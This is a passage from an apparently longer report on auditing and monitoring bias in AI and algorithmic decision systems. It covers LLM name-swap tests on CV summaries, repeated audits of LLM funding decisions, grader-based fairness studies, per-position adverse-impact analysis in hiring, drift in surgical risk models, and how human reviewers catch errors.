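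Paired tests miss any bias that doesn't depend on the signal the lender changes. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) point out in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* that people in different groups write differently and about different things, and that swapping names doesn't capture these differences. A model that marked down a style of English common in group B would therefore pass a name-swapping test. Artificial CVs may also be too easy for models to compare. When Castleman and colleagues used real CVs from an internet forum, the models' accuracy on unequal pairs fell by an average of 9 percentage points.

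### Equal averages and unstable summaries

A test that compares only group averages can miss a model that treats individuals erratically. For example, a model might score 1,000 CVs twice, once with a group A name and once with a group B name. The name makes no difference for 900 CVs, but the group B version scores two points lower for 50 and two points higher for the other 50. The average gap is zero, even though the name changed the scores of 100 CVs.

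In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in nearly a million CV summaries. They built 1,073 artificial CVs from US government job descriptions and matched them to real adverts. Each CV appeared under eight names, one for each gender in four racial or ethnic groups. GPT-4o mini and three open models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen) summarised every version in four sentences. The first three sentences had to report facts from the CV, and the fourth had to assess how well the applicant suited the job.

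The group averages were nearly equal, differing by less than one word in length and less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 for negative language to 1 for positive. To study the extremes, the researchers also ran each name twice and found the difference that only 5% of same-name pairs exceeded. They then counted how often changing the name changed the fourth sentence by more than that. For GPT-4o mini this happened about as often as with the same name, but for the open models it was considerably more common. In one case, Llama credited an applicant for a chief executive's job with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and with "staff management" under a Black man's. The two versions scored 0.08 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 of how strongly a sentence presents someone as taking charge.

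To see whether the wording mattered, the researchers asked two language models to score the applicants from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for summaries written by Gemma. "Large difference" is the share of applicants whose scores differed by two points or more across the eight versions. "Flips" is the share of name pairs in which one version scored at least 6 and the other didn't. Eight names make 28 pairs, so if six versions reach the cutoff and two don't, 12 of the 28 pairs (43%) flip.

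| What the judge read | Large difference, GPT-4o mini as judge | Flips, GPT-4o mini | Large difference, Gemma as judge | Flips, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CV | 5.4% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 14.0% | 8.8% | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 5.9% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the CVs, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence of the summary, these gaps nearly disappeared, so an ordinary audit would have found nothing wrong, but individual scores became much less stable. Scores based on full summaries were about as stable overall as those based on CVs, except for the tenth of applicants whose fourth sentences varied most in how far they presented the person as taking charge. Of these applicants, 15.2% had a large score difference with the full summary, about twice the rate with the CV.

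Much of the problem seems to be general instability, which changing the name makes somewhat worse. Between 72% and 88% of the cases with an extreme difference between names also had an extreme difference when the name stayed the same. The lender can check for this instability without group data by summarising each CV twice and sending the CV to a person if the two summaries differ a lot. The simulation used language models as judges, so it doesn't show how recruiters would react.

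### One audit repeated over 13 months

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same paired test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to models from five providers. Each model, acting as a venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a language-learning app and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, the matching pronouns and the university varied. The 36 names suggested men and women of six origins: white American, Latinx, French, Roma, Han Chinese and Kurdish. The six universities were Harvard, Oxford, Tsinghua and a less prestigious one in each of their countries. Combining the names and universities produced 216 invented founders, and each model assessed every founder 25 times per run.

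The preference for elite universities persisted, with their graduates receiving more money on average in all 16 runs of the original pitch. Facchini measured the gap with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the amounts. The values ranged from 0.17 to 0.88, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large by convention. In October 2026, six models also assessed pitches for five other kinds of startup. The preference was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Women received more than men in all 16 runs of the original pitch.

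Only one of the four models from 2025, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later, and its answers had changed. The extra money for elite founders fell from €16,950 to €12,966, and an advantage for French names over white American ones (d = 0.30) disappeared. The instructions were identical in both years, so they can't explain the change, and a joint test of nine effects suggests that chance is unlikely to explain it either (p = 0.005).

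But no single effect passed the stricter test, which corrected for multiple comparisons and treated the 36 names as the sample, rather than the 5,400 calls in each run. The names are the right sample because calling the model more often about the same three French women gives little information about French women's names in general. Dropping a single name reversed at least one small gap between origins in 13 of the 16 runs. A lender with a fixed budget should therefore test more names before repeating each one more often.

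The October run gave a rough idea of normal variation. GPT-4.1 changed at least four times as much over the year as over five weeks for elite education and for French names, but no more for gender. Other models were less steady. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities, for example, rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, though the model's name stayed the same. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, so it's unclear whether this was a lasting change or noise.

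The other three models were no longer available because Google and Mistral had shut theirs down and the company hosting DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Facchini compared each of the four original models with its provider's newer model.

| Provider | Extra money for elite founders, original model | Extra money, successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 |
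| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 |

The overall pattern of effects differed in all four pairs of models, but for elite education, only DeepSeek's change remained statistically significant after the strictest correction. OpenAI's two models were tested on the same day. The models in the other pairs were tested a year apart, so differences between them could also reflect other things that changed in that time.

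A narrow measure can mislead, as DeepSeek's results show. Among founders who received funding, the gap in amounts between elite and other founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403. But the new model favoured elite founders mainly in deciding whom to fund, and the gap in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. Mistral's gap in euros also shrank, but Cohen's d rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the new model's amounts varied much less and d divides by that variation. A monitor should record both the decision and the amount, in the original units.

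### When an audit expires

Facchini argues that a whole class of models shares the bias because they learn from similar data, while an audit describes one model on one date. When the provider changes or withdraws that model, the audit is out of date, but the bias can remain in later models. The company using the model may not know about the change. In October 2026, for example, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in a changelog, but nothing in the replies indicated it.

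Facchini also compared the notice that providers promise before they withdraw a generally available model with the notice they gave.

| Provider or host | Promised notice | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still in service |
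| Together AI, DeepSeek's host | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. These promises are in documentation that the providers can edit, and none of the public contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

Facchini recommends recording which model produced each response, repeating the audit whenever a provider announces a retirement or redirection, and testing a provider's successive models instead of only one. The lender would also need to rerun its pairs on a schedule, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave different results under unchanged names. It could avoid most of the problem by running an open model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it.

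The evidence that audits go out of date is strong where a provider has retired the audited model, because the audit didn't test the replacement. The evidence that bias persists is weaker. It comes from one task with invented founders, and Facchini chose to study elite education partly because the preference for it was large and common to all the models. Facchini also developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. Education isn't a protected trait, and Facchini doesn't claim that the preference is unfair. The advantage for French names is closer to what a bias audit usually looks for, and it didn't last. A lender that finds racial bias in one model therefore can't assume that the next version will or won't have it.

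### A second model as grader

Paired CVs suit a task the lender can define in advance, but customers can ask a chatbot anything. Eloundou and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, therefore started from real ChatGPT conversations. They took a user's first message and generated two replies, one for a user with a typically female name and one for a user with a typically male name. A second language model, GPT-4o, then judged which of these would be a harmful stereotype: giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man, the reverse, or neither. It judged each pair twice, with the replies in opposite orders, in case the order affected its answer.

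The researchers didn't tell the grader who each reply was for. In early versions they did, and the grader rated almost any difference as harmful, and often gave the same rating after they swapped the labels. The same pair of replies can't fit a stereotype in both directions, so swapping the labels is a simple test for any grader.

The final score is the rate of harmful stereotypes minus the rate of reverse stereotypes. In one example, a user asks for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects about half the time for Ashley and 5% of the time for Anthony. If the grader flags every pair in which one gets education and the other engineering, the score is

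(0.5 × 0.95) − (0.5 × 0.05) = 0.45

If both names led to education projects half the time, the score would be 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The subtraction removes chance differences and the grader's random errors, if those errors are equally common in both directions. It would also cancel out real stereotypes that run in opposite directions, although the researchers rarely found prompts where the reverse stereotype was more common. The method covers only the first message, so it would miss unequal treatment that develops later in a conversation.

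### Human checks of the grader

To measure the grader's errors, the researchers showed people some of the same pairs and compared the ratings. For gender they used 50 pairs.

| Comparison | Correlation with human ratings | Agreement on the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

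The grader was reasonably good on gender, although with only 50 pairs the true agreement could be between about 79% and 96%. It was much less reliable on race, so the low rates of racial stereotypes it reported are less certain.

Human checks also have limits. For privacy reasons, the raters saw only conversations from public datasets, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT's private traffic. Average human opinion is also an imperfect standard, since a grader may detect a stereotype that most raters don't recognise.

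### What developers report about real traffic

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary of the names study, reports harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall. For older models, the rate was as high as about 1% in some subject areas. Requests to write a story had the highest rate. Across 100,000 random chats, Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of replies by gender or race. The breakdown by subject gives each area equal weight, however common it is, and covers only about a third of prompts. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats, so 0.1% is not the share of all replies that contained a stereotype.

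A year later, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) described a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political perspectives each. The GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all replies showed signs of political bias.

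That figure is low partly because few conversations are political. If 1% of them were, a bias rate of 0.01% across all replies could mean that 1% of political replies were biased. The estimate also depends on how many biased replies the grader misses. If people reviewed 1,000 random replies that the grader had passed and found no bias, the rate of missed cases could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 times the published figure. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 reviews that also found no bias.

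A common objection is that developers are grading themselves. OpenAI chose the definition of bias, the sample and the grader, and in the political study GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers. In the names study, the researchers partly addressed this by also trying graders from other developers. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each agreed with people on gender 88% of the time, slightly less than OpenAI's own grader. But outsiders still have no access to the conversations, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside can reproduce their main results, though others can repeat the tests on public chats. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that providers study how their development choices affect fairness, or at least disclose enough for external researchers to do so.

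These figures are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of a newer model, warns that graders, datasets and policies change, so scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable. The lender would have the same problem if it rented its grader, because the provider could change that model too. To check for this, the lender could keep a fixed set of conversations that people have already rated and have the grader rate them again before each round of monitoring. If those ratings changed, a new bias figure might reflect a change in the grader rather than in the chatbot.

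## What checks of deployed systems have found

Researchers have tested most monitoring methods on simulations, public datasets or invented applicants. Few outsiders have been able to examine decisions made by a screening system that employers actually used. The main exception is the pymetrics study by Bommasani and colleagues, which covers 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

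### A vendor that had already checked for bias

An applicant for one of these jobs plays 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in that role from random people in its database. Applicants who play more like the employees get higher scores. The model never receives a name, a CV or the applicant's race.

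The vendor seems to have taken bias seriously. It aims to remove bias from every model before release. Outside researchers it paid to investigate found that it had constrained the seven models they inspected to avoid adverse impact. The vendor's own researchers also compared selection rates across all applications and found no difference that would call for scrutiny. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the 2026 study, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that she had expected the algorithms to be an example of best practice.

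Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants' applications and 52.5% of Black applicants', an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact. US guidelines assess discrimination one job at a time, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the comparison for each position. They counted adverse impact when a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant in a z-test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

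| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The last column counts applications, not people. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, and the headline of *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) does much the same. A higher share of Black applicants, 30.70%, applied to at least one of the 82 positions.

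The flagged positions received more than their share of applications. A z-test would flag popular positions more often even if the gaps were the same everywhere, because there are more applicants to compare. The flags therefore don't show that popular jobs had worse models.

If the models had recommended Black applicants for the flagged positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have gone forward. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points between Black and white applicants in the pooled figures.

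### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a finance job and a warehouse job.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 400 of 800 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Warehouse | 140 of 200 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 0.97 |

The finance model fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled ratio is nearly perfect. Half of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, which accepts most people, while only a fifth of the white applicants did. The gap would also disappear if the warehouse model favoured Black applicants, which is the version Stanford HAI describes. (Pooling can do the opposite too and create a gap that exists in no single place, as with the lender's strict and lenient branches.)

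In the pymetrics data, Black applicants submitted about 155,000 applications, so a pooled gap of 5.8 percentage points amounts to a shortfall of about 9,000 recommendations. The shortfall at the 82 flagged positions alone was 11,513, which suggests that here too, other positions partly offset it in the total.

Grouping positions by occupation did little to reveal adverse impact in individual positions. In computer and mathematical jobs, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just enough to pass, although 16.7% of the positions had adverse impact. Only the architecture and engineering group failed, with ratios of 0.65 for Black and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and it had at most 12 tested positions. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors measure each position separately. They note that official guidance for New York City's audit law appears to combine data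 across positions instead.

It is unclear why models that the vendor had debiased produced such gaps. Perhaps pymetrics tested each model on people who differed from those who later applied. In her interview with Smith, Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, a game about popping balloons measures willingness to take risks, and she points out that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line. She adds that the models learn from each firm's current staff, who may not be very diverse, but says the study has no causal evidence for either of her explanations.

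### The comparison group and the missing answers

The number of flagged positions depends on which groups are compared. US practice compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, which isn't always white applicants. When a position has few applicants, that group may have come out on top by chance. Suppose four groups of equal size have the same true chance of selection. A z-test would find a given group significantly below one particular other group 2.5% of the time, but significantly below whichever of the others did best about 6% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction accounts for testing many positions but not for picking the comparison group by its results, so more than 5% of the flagged positions could be false alarms.

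Chance is unlikely to explain the main result, though. The flagged positions had an average of 488 applications from Black applicants. With that many in each of two groups, a 29-percentage-point gap would be about nine standard errors.

Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136, or 17.6%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that this figure may be equally relevant to enforcement, since a regulator investigating a single employer has no reason to correct for hundreds of others. When race and sex are combined, positions with adverse impact against Black women received 43.84% of Black women's applications. However, this comparison uses the best result from a larger number of groups, so that result is more likely to be high by chance, and the sex of about half the applicants is unknown.

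Race is unknown for about 60% of applicants. Some may have declined to answer, and employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, so the information can be missing for a whole position. The researchers had no names from which to infer race, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants gave it. They could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants.

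Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total, because they could not count positions with too little data or affected applicants who didn't report their race. That seems right for the number of people affected, but the 10.62% figure could be too high or too low, because employers that allowed the question may differ from those that didn't.

The test also misses real gaps in positions with few applicants. With 30 Black applicants and 300 others, and 58% of the others selected, the gap would have to reach about 26 percentage points to be significant after the correction. The test would not flag an impact ratio of 0.6.

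### What adverse impact does not establish

Adverse impact can start an investigation in the United States, but it isn't proof of illegal discrimination. An employer can defend a test that predicts who will do the job well, and the researchers had no measure of job performance. They also couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Some of the positions may not fall under US law. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave none, and the most common city was London.

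Stanford HAI's statement that "these tools increase racial bias" goes further than the evidence, because the study doesn't compare the models with the choices the same employers would have made without them. The nearest comparison is an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That figure measures callbacks for equally qualified applicants, so it isn't directly comparable with 10.62%.

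The data came from one vendor, pymetrics, which agreed to share it and could remove confidential information but not change or block the findings. Vendors that refuse access may have better or worse models, and outsiders can't check. The records also end in 2022, so they can't be used to assess the language models that now read many CVs.

### Rejected everywhere

An employer that monitors only its own decisions can't tell whether models from the same vendor are also rejecting its applicants elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues could check this because each applicant had one ID across all employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% weren't recommended for any of them. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and if four decisions at that rate were independent, only about 3% of applicants would be rejected from all four positions.

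In their own, more careful comparison, the researchers used each position's actual selection rate to calculate how often different, randomly chosen applicants would all have failed. For every number of applications, the observed rate of people being rejected everywhere was higher than the calculated rate. In the data from Kline and colleagues, where the firms shared no single screening vendor, the same calculation predicted the number of people rejected everywhere almost exactly.

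Two features of the system help explain the excess. An applicant can play the games only once every 330 days, so one poor session counts for every application in that period. Also, 42 of the models served more than one company, so an applicant could receive the same score twice while believing that two employers had assessed her separately.

To see whether applying elsewhere would help, the researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But when the researchers limited the choice to models for jobs that similar applicants had sought, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing all of them below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

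These rejections may have been correct, since a person who is unsuited to one job may be unsuited to similar ones. The extreme cases are also rare. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and about 21 of them (4%) were rejected from all ten. Still, 84% of applicants applied only once, so the data can't show how often they would have gotten the same result again.

### Ten years of surgical predictions

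The pymetrics study combines four years into one figure per position, so it doesn't show whether the gaps grew or shrank. The best evidence on change over time comes from *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which used records of 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals. The researchers trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days, then tested them on each quarter from 2014 to 2023. The models imitate a risk calculator that surgeons have used for over a decade, but the researchers ran them only on past records, so no doctor used their predictions to treat a patient.

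Each model had two versions. One stayed as it was in 2013. For the other, an ADWIN detector monitored calibration (how well predicted risks matched actual outcomes) across all patients together. When calibration got worse, a program adjusted the predictions to fit recent cases. Over the ten years, it adjusted the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

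The table shows how some of the gaps between groups changed.

| Model | Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to about its original size |
| Death | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia | Accuracy, Black and white patients | Widened | Widened |
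| Pneumonia | Calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stayed about the same |

The updates stabilised overall calibration in the death and pneumonia models, as intended, but didn't restore their overall accuracy. In the readmission model, they restored both calibration and accuracy. A hospital that watched only overall calibration would have concluded that the pneumonia model was fine while the model's accuracy gap between Black and white patients kept growing.

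The last row of the table shows that a smaller gap between groups doesn't always mean a better model. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap. The updates improved the predictions, but they corrected men's more than women's and left a larger gap than in the original model. A monitor should therefore report each group's figure as well as the difference, because a hospital judged only on the gap could be rewarded for letting its model deteriorate.

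Accuracy can also hide missed cases. Only about 2% of patients get pneumonia, so the pneumonia model's accuracy depends almost entirely on the patients who stay well. In 2013 the model was 9 points more accurate for women than for men, but among patients who got pneumonia, the share it caught was 18 points lower for women. The readmission model had the same pattern, with a difference of 14 points. When the readmission model was updated, its accuracy recovered, but the overall share of readmissions it caught fell below the original level.

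About 91% of the operations were on men, which probably explains why the updates tended to suit them. For example, a model might predict a 3% risk of pneumonia for everyone when the true risk has fallen to 2% for men but stayed at 3% for women. The overall rate would then be about 2.1%. If an update lowered every prediction to 2.1%, the predictions would be almost exactly right for men but nearly a percentage point too low for women. Checking each group separately would catch this, although it would take longer to get a reliable figure for groups with few patients.

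Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They judged some trends by eye, and they used a stricter significance level of 1% instead of correcting for testing many measures. The figures for women were imprecise in any single quarter, and there were too few patients of other races to include. The study gives good evidence that gaps can move in different directions after release, but it can't be used to predict which way they will move in another hospital or with another kind of model. Facchini's repeated audit of language models also suggests that gaps can change, since the advantage for French names had disappeared a year later.

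### How many organisations look

The best figures on how many organisations test for bias come from US hospitals. In 2023, about 65% of 2,425 hospitals surveyed by the American Hospital Association used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy but only 44% for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to run these checks.

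Bias testing was more common in 2024, when 57% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested most or all of their models for bias. Another 17% had tested some or a few. But 21% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested its models, although the survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology. Only 31% of independent hospitals had tested most or all of their models, half the rate among hospitals that belonged to a larger system.

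These figures may overstate how much testing hospitals do. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that hospitals reported what share of models had been evaluated with data from the hospital or its health system. A system with twenty hospitals could therefore run one pooled test of a model, and all twenty could count that model as evaluated. The pymetrics results show how much a pooled test can miss. A hospital could also count a model that was tested only once, several years ago, and the survey didn't cover the test results.

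Hospitals' use of AI has since grown. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. The share using generative AI, which writes text such as visit notes and discharge summaries, more than doubled in a year to 77%. Hospitals with AI used it for an average of nine tasks. The study did not cover testing, so the 2024 figures on bias remain the most recent, and they concern only predictive models. It is not known how many hospitals check generated text for bias.

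Evidence from other industries is thinner. NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), from the association of US state insurance regulators, found that 70% of health insurers used AI to detect fraud and 62% used it to process claims. Nearly 92% had principles for governing AI, and insurers also said they tested for drift and bias. But a company can adopt principles without ever calculating a selection rate, so the 92% figure is a poor measure of how many monitor their systems properly.

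Employers seem to be further behind. The law firm Littler surveyed more than 300 US executives in 2026, and fewer than half of their organisations had adopted measures such as a procedure for vetting AI vendors or an internal oversight committee, according to the trade news site HR Dive. Vetting matters because most employers buy their screening software. Bana told Smith that buyers tend to accept audits without questioning them. An employer that had asked pymetrics for evidence would have received pooled figures that showed no problem.

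### Finding a gap and reducing it

Checking each position separately can reveal large disparities after relatively few applications. If a model recommended 58% of one group and 29% of another, a z-test would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap after about 40 applicants from each group, or about 70 at the stricter significance level that the correction required for the pymetrics data. The flagged positions averaged nearly 500 applications from Black applicants, so such checks could have found many of the gaps early, provided that applicants had reported their race.

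These studies show that outsiders can find bias in a system's records and that a check at launch isn't enough. They don't show that monitoring leads to fairer decisions, because none of them compares sites that monitor their systems with sites that don't. Bommasani and colleagues examined old decisions, Davis and colleagues compared updated models with unchanged ones on old records, and the surveys count tests without recording what followed.

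To test whether monitoring narrows the gaps, a study could introduce it at randomly chosen hospitals first, then measure the gaps a year later both there and at the hospitals still waiting for it. Comparing hospitals that already test for bias with those that don't wouldn't settle the question, because the ones that test also have more money and expertise.

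## Whether human reviewers correct biased recommendations

Many organisations rely on staff to catch a system's mistakes before they cause harm. At the lender, the model recommends approving or refusing each application, and a loan officer makes the final decision, which is called an override if it departs from the recommendation. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the EU's data protection supervisor regards oversight as meaningful only if it improves decisions (EDPS, 2025).

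### What a reviewer has to do

If a broken feed leaves an applicant's income blank and the model recommends refusing her, the loan officer can correct the mistake only by noticing the blank, finding out what she earns, and having the authority and time to approve the loan. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar list by Sterz and colleagues, in which an overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (not being exhausted, for example) and the intention to do the job properly.

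The officer must also avoid adding a bias of her own. If she phones applicants from group A about missing payslips but not applicants from group B, the gap between the groups will widen even if all her overrides are correct.

Reviewers can rely on automated recommendations too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a machine's recommendations even when following them would lead to better decisions, and it often develops after people see the machine make a mistake.

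### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory separates how well people can spot something from how readily they say they have spotted it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. A hit means reversing a wrong recommendation, and a false alarm means reversing a right one.

Suppose the model recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong.

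| | Wrong refusals reversed (hits) | Right refusals reversed (false alarms) | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Lenient reviewer | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 200 |
| Cautious reviewer | 50 of 100 (50%) | 41 of 900 (4.6%) | 91 |

The lenient reviewer catches most of the model's wrong refusals but doubles the total number of mistakes, because she also overturns some of the correct refusals, which are nine times as common. The cautious reviewer catches only half of the wrong refusals and leaves slightly fewer mistakes than the model made alone.

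The two reviewers are equally skilled. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for skill (d′, or sensitivity) and for the amount of evidence a reviewer demands (c, the criterion):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

H is the hit rate and FA the false-alarm rate. Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Both reviewers have a d′ of about 1.7. The lenient one has a c of 0 and the cautious one a c of 0.84, which means she wants stronger evidence before she reverses a recommendation.

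The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs. A reviewer should override when the evidence in front of her is at least β* times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a right one:

β* = (share right / share wrong) × (V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)

V_CR is the value of leaving a right recommendation alone, V_H the value of a hit, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed error. If the lender cares only about the number of mistakes, β* is 900/100, or 9. An equally skilled reviewer who used that threshold would reverse 32 wrong refusals and 14 right ones, leaving 82 mistakes. But if the lender considers refusing a good applicant nine times as bad as approving a bad one, β* falls to 1, and the lenient reviewer's threshold is exactly right. Loan officers can't work out the right threshold unless the lender tells them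 how it weighs the two mistakes.

A reviewer can also require more evidence to overturn a refusal for one group than for another. If she requires less for group A than for group B, she might reverse 80% of the model's wrong refusals in group A and 50% in group B, even though she is equally good at telling wrong refusals from correct ones in both. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies of AI assistance usually measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, which don't show whether a design has changed how much evidence people require.

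To measure d′ and c, the lender has to know which recommendations were wrong, and it seldom finds this out for refusals. It can instead plant cases with known errors in the officers' queue. If an officer catches all three planted errors, for example, the hit rate is 100%, for which Φ⁻¹ is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a case to the hits and one to the total, which gives 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. An estimate from so few errors is very rough, so the lender would have to combine several rounds.

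### Why a reviewer can't see a disparity one case at a time

Correcting errors in individual files differs from correcting a disparity between groups, which appears only when many files are compared. In the lender's first month, the model approved 50% of applicants in group A and 42% in group B. Everyone it refused had a low score, and refused applicants in both groups had the same 30% chance of repaying. An officer who reviewed a refusal from group B would therefore find nothing to distinguish it from a refusal in group A.

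She wouldn't notice the pattern over time either. If she handles 20 applications a day, four of them from group B, then after five weeks she will have seen 400 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Even if she kept a perfect tally, an 8-point gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. In practice she wouldn't keep a tally, and she might not know which group each applicant belonged to.

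It is also unclear what standard of fairness a reviewer should apply. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether a reviewer at a company using a hiring system must follow the developer's interpretation of fairness. If nobody has settled what the unbiased outcome was, it is hard to tell whether the reviewer has corrected a bias or the AI has misled her.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. People in the real-time layer check single outputs and can stop or change them. Those in the systemic layer use data from days or weeks of decisions to monitor properties such as group fairness. A third layer checks that the organisation meets its legal and contractual duties.

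Officers who check single cases can still narrow a gap without knowing it exists, if the errors are visible and fall mostly on one group. If 80 of the 100 wrong refusals came from a feed that failed for group B, and officers caught half of those 80, 40 more people in that group would get loans, raising its selection rate by 2 points.

### Professionals who knew that the AI could discriminate

The largest experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination comes from the European Commission's research centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do two tasks. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, and in the second task they received money, invested it at a profit and decided how much to return to the lender. These people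 became the "applicants" for jobs and loans.

The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. Both used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left out those two traits, which lowered measured accuracy from about 92% to 85%.

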